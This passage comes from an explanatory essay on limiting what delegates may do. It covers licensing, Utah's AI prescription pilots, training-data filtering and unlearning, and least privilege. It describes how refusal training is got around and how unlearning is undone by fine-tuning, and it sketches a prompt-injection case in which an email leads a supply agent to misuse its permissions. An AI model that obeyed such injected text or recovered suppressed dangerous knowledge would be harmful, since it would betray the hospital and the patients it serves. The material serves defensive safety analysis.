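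De Mercurio and Wynn sued the county and its sheriff. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, the county agreed to pay $600,000 to settle their claims of wrongful arrest and defamation (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) calls the settlement confirmation that their work was authorized. That is their view, but the settlement was not a ruling, so it did not decide whether the courts had the power to permit the entry.

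The case is mildly encouraging for the optimist. The testers could break into courthouses, and their skill did nothing to keep them within their contract. The trade depends on clients trusting testers to stop at the limits of the agreed scope. But this is only one case, and testers work under their own names, with careers to lose and burglary laws that apply as soon as they leave the scope. The record might also miss a tester who secretly kept a copy of a client's files.

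The case also shows that even a perfectly obedient delegate can get into trouble. A principal can permit only what it has the right to permit, and the delegate may have no good way to check where that right ends. De Mercurio and Wynn went to jail despite having a signed contract. The hospital's supply agent could have a similar problem if the hospital told it to log in to a wholesaler's stock system with a former employee's password. The agent would be within its mandate, but the wholesaler could still reasonably treat it as an intruder.

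## Professional licenses that tie permission to tested competence

A company that hires penetration testers has to judge their skill itself, whereas the state and the hospital both check surgeons' skill before letting them operate on patients. The state's permission is a *license*, and the range of work it covers is the profession's *scope of practice*.

### From medical school to the operating room

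In the United States, a future surgeon spends four years in medical school and then enters residency, a period of supervised hospital work. She must also pass a three-step national examination, and she usually takes the last step during residency. A state medical board can license her once she has passed all three steps and completed the required part of her residency, often only a year or two. Boards also ask about criminal convictions and past discipline, so they check character to some extent as well as skill.

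A doctor's medical license is not specific to surgery. To become a certified surgeon, she must finish her residency, which takes at least five years in general surgery, and pass a specialty board's examinations. Certification is voluntary, though many hospitals and insurers expect it.

A hospital decides which operations a licensed surgeon may perform there by granting her *privileges* for particular procedures. She might be allowed to remove gallbladders but not to transplant livers. Safriet (2011), in *Federal Options for Maximizing the Value of Advanced Practice Nurses*, quotes the American Medical Association's policy that hospitals should grant privileges individually, according to a physician's education, training, experience and "demonstrated current competence". Typically, the head of the department reviews how often she has performed the procedure and the results, and a colleague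 may watch her first few operations.

Federal rules require hospitals that take part in Medicare to keep a list of each surgeon's privileges. Staff can check the list before they book an operating room, so lacking a privilege can also limit a surgeon's access to the room.

### What health workers can do and what they may do

Safriet, a law professor, describes a gap between what health workers *can* do and what they *may* do. By "can" she means "can do competently", which is narrower than the set F. For example, a psychiatrist is physically able to cut into a patient's retina, but would probably blind the patient.

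A physician's license permits far more than any physician can do well. Physicians were the first health workers to win legal recognition, and by the early 20th century every state had a law that defined medicine very broadly. Washington's definition includes treating any human condition, "real or imaginary", and penetrating human tissue. Well into the 1970s, only physicians could legally pierce ears. Under laws like these, a physician may practice psychiatry one day and retinal surgery the next. Most would never try, but Safriet attributes this to common sense, professional ethics, hospital privileges and concerns about insurance rather than to licensing law.

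Other health professions had to carve their scopes of practice out of medicine's, and many of their members are permitted to do less than they are able to do. One example is nurse practitioners, who have graduate training in diagnosing and treating patients. Safriet imagines a nurse with advanced training who is licensed in two neighboring states. In State A, she examines patients, prescribes drugs and admits people to hospital on her own authority. In State B, a composite of the stricter states, she is not allowed to stitch a cut, and she can examine a student athlete but not sign the form.

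When Louisiana's medical board reserved certain pain treatments for physicians, it accepted that a nurse anesthetist might be an expert in them, but wrote that "expertise cannot, in and of itself, supply authority under law to practice medicine".

Pharmacists know a great deal about drugs, but they usually need a prescriber's approval to renew a prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without that approval, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. Arizona and Oklahoma allow such refills only in a declared state of emergency. A pharmacist who moved from Utah to Arizona would know just as much about blood-pressure tablets but would be permitted to do less for a patient who had run out of them.

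Six US regulatory bodies have proposed a way to decide such cases. DeAngelis, Hatherill, Safriet and colleagues, in *Changes in Healthcare Professions’ Scope of Practice*, recommend that legislators apply four tests before they add a task to a profession's scope:

- The task should fit the way the profession has developed.
- The profession's training should prepare people for the task, with some means of measuring their competence.
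- There should be evidence that the change would benefit patients.
- The regulator should be able to set standards and discipline anyone who does the task badly.

On this view, the only thing that matters is whether the people in question can do the task safely, not whether another profession already does it.

Safriet contributed to this proposal, and she openly argues for giving nurses wider scopes of practice. In her 2011 paper she takes their competence as given, saying that numerous studies had confirmed it. Later evidence is more mixed.

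### Nurse practitioners in emergency departments

The economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen compared nurse practitioners with physicians in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022). They used records from 44 emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which had recently begun to let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision.

Directly comparing nurse practitioners' patients with physicians' patients could mislead, because the sickest patients may go to physicians. Chan and Chen therefore used the staff roster. A patient who arrives when more nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see one, but should otherwise resemble a patient who arrives at a similar time on another day.

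On average, the nurse practitioners did worse than the physicians. Their patients stayed 11% longer in the department, their care cost 7% more, and preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days were 20% more common. But skill varied more within each profession than between the two. In a random pair of one nurse practitioner and one physician, the nurse practitioner was better 38% of the time.

That figure would be 50% if the type of license were unrelated to skill, and zero if every physician were better than every nurse practitioner. The license is therefore a real but fairly weak sign of skill in this setting. A department that hired only physicians would turn away many nurse practitioners who are better than some of the physicians it hired.

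The study is open to several objections. Many nurse practitioners train mainly for primary care, so studying them in an emergency department may put them at a disadvantage. Mundinger and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or physicians for primary care and found no significant difference in the patients' health after six months. Shifts with more nurse practitioners might also differ in other ways that affect patients, such as crowding. The risk was also small to begin with, so it remains small after a 20% increase.

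The two results are compatible if the gap in skill depends on the task. That would be a reason to grant permission task by task, as hospitals do with clinical privileges, and to rely less on a person's profession.

### Permission one task at a time

Medical schools and hospitals increasingly train people this way too. In 2005 the medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing clinical work into *entrustable professional activities*, units of work, such as admitting a patient to a ward, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready.

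For each activity, the trainee moves up through five levels. At first she only watches. She then does the work with a supervisor in the room, later with one who is nearby and can come quickly, and eventually without supervision. At the highest level she supervises others. A trainee might admit patients unsupervised while still needing a supervisor in the room for a spinal tap.

Supervisors consider more than technical skill when deciding whether a trainee may work alone. In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (2020), ten Cate and H. Carrie Chen also list integrity, reliability and humility, which includes knowing when to ask for help. A slightly clumsy trainee who always calls for help in time may be safer alone than a more skillful one who never does. The method's weakness is that it depends on supervisors' opinions, and a busy supervisor may let a trainee work alone because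 nobody is free to watch her.

The hospital could treat its supply agent the same way. The chief pharmacist might approve every order for the first month, review orders a day later for the next three months, and check only a sample after that.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Some people want to bring AI itself into the licensing system. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorized this and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the system. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, asked whether regulators should license clinical AI much as they license clinicians. Licensing is attractive partly because regulators normally assess a medical device for a defined use, an approach that poorly suits a language model that can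 discuss almost any illness.

Utah has already tried something similar, in a pilot announced in January 2026 in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system has no license. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promises to take no enforcement action over the renewals as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms.

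The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs on an agreed list, which had 192 entries at launch. The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs she takes and changes in her health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. She can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a physician.

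Supervision is meant to decrease in stages, much as it does for a trainee. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state must be satisfied that the system is safe before each change.

But 250 patients are not many for 192 drugs. If each patient renewed one drug, physicians would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug in the first stage. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, with 250 prescriptions for each class of drug.) Even 250 patients without a serious error wouldn't confidently rule out an error rate of one in a hundred. If the chance of a serious error is p for each patient, the chance of seeing none among 250 patients is (1 − p)^250, which is still about 5% when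 p is 1.2%.

#### Early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 renewals, and physicians disagreed with about 65 of them. In the next stage, renewals like those 65 would reach the pharmacy before a physician had seen them.

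A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may also have tended to accept a recommendation already in front of them. The state has begun an independent review.

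#### The critics

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment because a patient can otherwise stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch. This addresses the concern about the first stage, but the board's argument applies mainly to later stages. The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals that a physician does not review at the time.

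Utah's AI office accepted part of the criticism in its May memorandum. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not her recent blood tests or why a specialist stopped a drug. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It argued that human prescribers also often renew prescriptions with incomplete records, and that many patients go without their medicine because they can't easily see a doctor. It recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full records.

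The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the drug list and requiring recent blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the original screening had apparently missed something.

The office also proposed changing Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For renewals made under the pilot, the office wanted to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap. A physician who renews the wrong drug can lose her license and her savings. Software has no license or savings to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company, and a cap that low would hardly deter it.

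#### From renewals to first prescriptions

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has since added three more pilots. In one, an AI from Nolla Health chooses a patient's first acne treatment, but it may prescribe only eight creams and other topical medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that supervision decreases in a similar way. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' weekly, and at least 10% of prescriptions a month after that. Nolla met with the licensing board before it got approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list.

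### What an examination can't show

Passing a licensing examination shows that a candidate can do what it tested, but it doesn't rule out other abilities. Licensing boards have never needed a pharmacist to prove that she can't perform surgery, because human skill is narrow enough for them to assume she can't.

An AI system can pass the same examination and still be able to do more than the license permits. In its application, for example, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases to show that its system was fit to renew prescriptions. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study is fairly weak evidence, because the company's founders co-wrote it and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription. But if it is even roughly right, the system can choose new treatments, which the agreement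 forbids.

Such a system's disposition or some barrier around it must therefore keep it within its scope. Utah's AI office mentions "hard stops" against unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances, though outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. A separate program that rejects every drug missing from the list would be an access limit, and could work well because drug names are easy to check. But it would not limit advice, so the system could still change a patient's treatment by telling her to take two tablets a day instead of one, without sending the pharmacy anything.

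A board could ask an AI to plan a forbidden treatment and see whether it fails, but failed attempts alone can't prove that it is unable to plan one. The board would learn more by testing the AI's disposition. It could have thousands of simulated patients beg, lie or threaten in order to get a forbidden drug, and count how often the AI gave in. The result would apply only to the version tested. Doctronic proposes feeding clinical outcomes back into its system's training, so the system that physicians check in the first stage may differ from the one that later works with less supervision.

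The principle that permission should follow competence works well for nurse practitioners, who lose little by it and whose patients gain access to care. It can expand one person's permissions only so far, since nobody can become competent in every specialty. But if an AI kept passing examinations, the principle would justify adding one task after another until the system had something like a physician's general license. Regulators applying their tests would allow each addition if the system could do the new task safely, but those tests were not designed for deciding how much any one practitioner should be able to do in total.

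A general medical license is tolerable partly because a psychiatrist knows he can't perform retinal surgery, and no hospital would let him use an operating room to attempt it. An AI with reasonable skill in every specialty would have less reason to hold back, and hospitals couldn't stop it from writing prescriptions by denying it an operating room.

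## Limiting what an AI system knows

A developer can try to keep an AI model ignorant of a subject such as pharmacology, either by leaving the subject out of its training or by removing the knowledge afterwards. If this works, the model's ignorance is a capability limit.

Developers mainly want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers usually study the problem with safer subjects, and two of the teams discussed here chose medicine. Researchers count text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. They often measure knowledge by a model's *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts each next token in a text. A model that knows little medicine therefore has a high loss on medical articles.

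### Refusal training and unlearning

The usual way to stop a model from giving out dangerous information is *refusal training*, which fine-tunes the model to decline but leaves the knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that people can easily get around refusal training.

In unlearning, a more ambitious approach, the developer trains a finished model further so that it loses what it knows about a subject. Researchers still often use a 2024 method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), for comparison. When the model processes text on the unwanted subject, RMU pushes its internal activity toward a random pattern, and on other text it keeps the activity roughly the same. *Circuit breaking*, also from 2024, is meant to scramble the activity on the unwanted subject by turning it at right angles to its original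 direction.

Models treated in these ways answer questions on the subject badly, but later tests found that they still had much of the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could consistently undo such methods within several hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. It also reports that fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored a model's knowledge of dangerous biology after circuit breaking had suppressed it.

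The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the model that biology, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights even when the model could not retrieve it. Honest users could also restore access to it by accident, for example if a hospital fine-tuned such a model on delivery records.

### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning about biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights (or *parameters*), on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the documents and left out those related to biological threats for the others.

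A simple program searched each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small language model could then judge the rest, which saved some harmless biology texts from removal. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and discarded every document with two or more suspicious terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

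The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so even a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can score fairly well. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model can't compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did.

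Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to teach the subject back. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as the earlier methods could withstand. The Wikipedia text that undid circuit breaking had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, which is good evidence that they had never learned it.

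Even so, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two specialized chips. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They think suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. Experts spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's questions and the accompanying text, and collecting truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. But nobody has established how good the text needs to be, so this obstacle is plausible but unproven.

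#### The cost to other skills

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in skills unrelated to biology in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The tests could still have missed something, because the filter also discarded a lot of useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier flagged 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The hospital might well object to a model that had lost so much ordinary biology, since its agent has to know which products the wards can substitute for each other.

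O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had another model rewrite documents on the subject to include errors, hoping that a model with false beliefs would be harder to teach. This made relearning slightly slower at best. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores, perhaps because it familiarized them with biological language and made the test answers easier to guess.

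Filtering also seems better suited to removing facts than to shaping tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and sometimes found the resulting models easier to talk into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any specific knowledge. If so, a developer can use filtering to limit what a model is able to do but can't rely on it to give the model good tendencies.

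### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. In the gentler version, the model could read medical words as context, but training did not teach it to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaced the words, so the model never saw them.

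In the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the U.S. medical licensing examination, the filtered models scored close to chance. They lost a little knowledge of biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

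These models often answered medical questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Lacking medical knowledge doesn't stop a model from giving wrong answers, so the hospital would want its supply agent to decline medical tasks as well as lack the knowledge to do them well.

A model does not seem to need an understanding of medicine to recognize a medical question and refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed learned the distinction poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

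Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. It had more trouble distinguishing subjects within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. So it would probably be hard to train such a model to refuse questions about doses but answer questions about vaccine storage.

Token filtering was also fairly durable. At 1.8 billion parameters, bringing the model's medical loss back to the unfiltered model's level took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as durable as RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering over the older methods they tested.

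The filter depends on correctly identifying which tokens are medical. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time, and filtering became much less effective when they deliberately added a few more errors. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but this also makes the model worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford also produced their labels with help from large language models far more capable than the ones they were training, which a developer training the world's most capable model could not do.

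### Confining a subject to part of the model

Shilov and colleagues look for a method that tolerates labeling errors. They reserve a small part of the model for what it learns about the unwanted subject, then delete that part after training.

Suppose the subject is biology. When the model trains on text labeled as biology, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text that clearly isn't biology, the reserved parameters are turned off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. When the label is uncertain, the whole model trains in the usual way. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

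The reserved part of the model also seems to absorb knowledge from text that nobody labeled. Once it has specialized in biology, unlabeled passages about biology tend to change it more than text on other subjects does. Shilov and colleagues used children's stories in English and Spanish to measure how much knowledge still leaked into the rest of the model. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled and then deleted the reserved part after training. The remaining model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

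They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared it with two filtered models, one trained without articles classified as biology and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. After they deleted the part, their model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model, but it still knew more about the neighboring subjects than the more strictly filtered one.

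This selectivity reduced general knowledge by as much as cutting training compute by 5% or 6% would. It also didn't make biology harder to relearn than strict filtering did. Both models needed 350 steps and about 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 325 steps and 85 million tokens for the model trained without biology articles. After RMU, relearning took only 50 steps and 13 million tokens.

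A developer that uses this method also gets two models from one training run. It can keep the complete model for users it trusts, such as medical researchers, and give everyone else the version with the reserved part deleted.

### Training against a subject

A model can still learn about a subject from the text that remains after the developer removes documents about it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed documents to push the model in the opposite direction during pretraining.

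They ranked documents by how medical they were and removed the highest-ranked ones until they had taken out 20% of the training text. They then trained the model on the rest, interrupting every 50 steps for a single step of *suppression* on the most medical documents. In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the weights θ to

θ − η∇L

where L is the loss on a piece of text, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The model therefore becomes better at predicting the text. A suppression step changes the weights to

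θ + cη∇L

so the model becomes worse at predicting medical text, and c sets how strongly. The ordinary steps in between help to repair damage to other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. For each one, they counted how many tokens of medical research text it had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results for the largest models are below. The losses are differences from the unfiltered model before any relearning, so a smaller number means less of the wanted knowledge was lost.

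| Method | Loss on general text | Loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, relearning required more than 20 times as much training as with document filtering alone. Suppression slightly reduced general knowledge and reduced biology knowledge somewhat more. Its advantage grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters to 13.5 times at 521 million. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others.

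Choosing when to start suppression involves another trade-off. When Glarou and Jaggi started it 60% of the way through pretraining, medicine became somewhat harder to relearn. But at 521 million parameters, the late start also damaged the model's knowledge of biology more.

Relearning still took little data in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and relearning eventually overcame every method in the comparison. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model stayed ahead of the filtered one throughout relearning, but the token-filtered model had caught up with it by the end.

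#### Comparing the relearning costs

Undoing a document filter took 100,000 tokens of further training in Glarou and Jaggi's study and 85 to 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' study. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, 305 million tokens did not fully undo it.

The results probably differ partly because the teams measured relearning differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as having relearned once it could predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model, and it may have reached that point partly by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts, which a model has to come across before it can learn them. The models, subjects and filters also differed. A figure such as "20 times as many tokens" is therefore useful for comparing methods within an experiment, but a developer can't use it to predict how long a real model would stay ignorant.

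### Knowledge from outside the weights

A model that has never learned a subject can still answer questions about it when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another model, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both supplied the passages and trained the models further on the subject.

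O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a passage can also read it himself, so the model may not help him much. This is less reassuring when the model is a delegate with its own web browser, because it can act on what it finds without a person learning anything. The hospital could remove the browser, but it would then rely on an access limit as well as on the model's ignorance.

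The same weakness can be useful to a company that runs the model on its own computers. It could train the model without data on a dangerous subject and let only trusted users connect it to a library that covers the subject. The model's knowledge would then depend on who was using it, and the company wouldn't need a separate model for each group.

A model might also work out facts that nobody gave it. Researchers have less direct evidence on this, but Rathi and Radford note that a text can improve a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. Their classifier detects medical knowledge, so it wouldn't filter out such a text. A strong enough model that had never seen a dosing guide might still estimate a dose from chemistry, physiology and a few published case reports. Its estimates would be less reliable without the guide, but it could still get some prescriptions right.

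### Facts, skills and larger models

Most of these experiments measure whether a model can recall facts or predict text, but carrying out a task often takes more than that. WMDP-Bio, for example, tests knowledge related to biological weapons but not the ability to plan laboratory work or correct a failed procedure. A low score could show that a model lacks important facts, but not how much it could contribute if someone supplied them.

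Documents that contain a fact are also easier to identify than documents that contribute to a skill. A developer can look for pages on particular viruses. But someone who can read a program closely enough to repair it already has much of the skill needed to find a security flaw in it, so a filter that removed all the text relevant to finding flaws would remove a good deal of ordinary programming.

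The models in these experiments were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and filtering may work better or worse on larger ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect as models grew, though they warn that the trend might reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model grows, which suggests that larger models need more accurate filters. But malicious documents are designed to influence the model, so a few ordinary medical articles may have less effect.

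Anthropic has tried to reduce a skill selectively in a much more capable model. Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026. At the time, the company was limiting access to its stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the risk that people would use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, and that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" these capabilities. The announcement doesn't explain the method or give a measured effect.

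The system card that Anthropic published with the model, a report on its abilities and risks, does not seem to show a large reduction either. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi summarizes the model's cyber results as similar to those of the previous model, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 73.8%.

Level scores don't prove that the attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill failed. Anthropic described the model as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, so its cyber skill might also have risen without the reduction. The reduction may have canceled out that gain, or there may have been no gain to cancel. The clearest test would be to train a second copy without the reduction and compare the two, as the academic teams did with their small models. Quartz (2026) reported that the later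 Claude Opus 5 improved at cyber tasks even though Anthropic had withheld cyber-focused training, which is some reason to think Opus 4.7 would have improved too.

In addition to the reduction, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with software that detects and blocks requests for prohibited or high-risk cyber work. It also invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate purposes such as penetration testing. A tester who gets access uses a model that still has much of the relevant skill, and her use of it is again limited mostly by what she is permitted to do.

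## Limiting the tools and access an AI system has

A developer that can't remove a skill from a model can still withhold the means to use it. The hospital's supply agent may know how to choose a dose, but it can't prescribe one without write access to the prescription system. Engineers have needed limits of this kind since many people began to share one computer, long before AI agents existed.

### Least privilege

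*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the paper grew out of five design principles that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early multi-user system.

The hospital's agent doesn't need to see patients' diagnoses to do its job, so under this principle the hospital shouldn't let it, even if the agent is entirely trustworthy. Then a mistake by the agent, or an intruder who takes control of it, can't expose the diagnoses.

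Access control enforces such decisions. One method gives each file an *access control list* of those who may use it. Another gives each user or program a *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. "Ticket" is the less confusing word, because a capability in computer security is a grant of authority, which is nearly the opposite of the ability that a capability limit restricts.

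Engineers who authorize a program also usually give it access in the same step, so its permission and its ability grow together.

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does the same thing every day, because an engineer can list the files it uses. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to apply it to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. In a shortage, the supply agent might need to check a wholesaler the hospital has never used. Granting it access to every wholesaler beforehand gives up much of the protection, but without that access the agent may get stuck when it would be most useful.

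### The confused deputy

Even a program with minimal privileges can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for the machine. The compiler kept statistics in its own folder, which also held the company's billing records, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could ask the compiler to write debugging information to a file of their choice, and one user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that folder.

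The compiler did what the user asked, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Programming it to refuse the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

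Hardy's preferred solution was tickets. The company would give the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and each user would supply a ticket for the file that should receive the debugging information. A user who knew the name of the billing file but had no ticket for it could not have the compiler write debugging information there.

AI agents are probably easier to confuse than compilers, because both their instructions and the other text they read are in ordinary language. In *prompt injection*, an outsider places text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. If an email from a wholesaler led the supply agent to mark a rival's drug as unavailable, the wholesaler would have used the prescription system without access to it.

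In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including CISA, issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). TechInformed reports that the guidance includes a confused-deputy scenario and warns that an agent with too many privileges can amplify a single compromise.

Tickets help less with prompt injection than they did with the compiler. The supply agent holds a ticket for marking drugs as short because its job requires one. The wholesaler's email can get the agent to misuse that ticket by changing its idea of what the hospital wants, without supplying a ticket or naming a file.

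### How harmless permissions combine

Suppose the hospital lets the agent read the pharmacy's mailbox to find delivery notices. If the agent can also send email, it can forward a patient's letter from the mailbox to anyone with an email address. Removing either permission prevents this, because the agent then either can't send the letter or can't read it in the first place.

F is the set of acts a delegate could carry out. Two permissions together can add acts to F that neither adds alone. Someone who reviews permissions one at a time could easily approve both and miss what they allow together. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Most of these combinations will be harmless, but nobody can know which ones without checking.

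Information combines in the same way. A list of the drugs delivered to each ward and a list of who is in which bed each reveal little about any patient. But if a ward with one patient receives an HIV drug, the two lists together reveal that patient's diagnosis. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the person who requested the result is allowed to see it.

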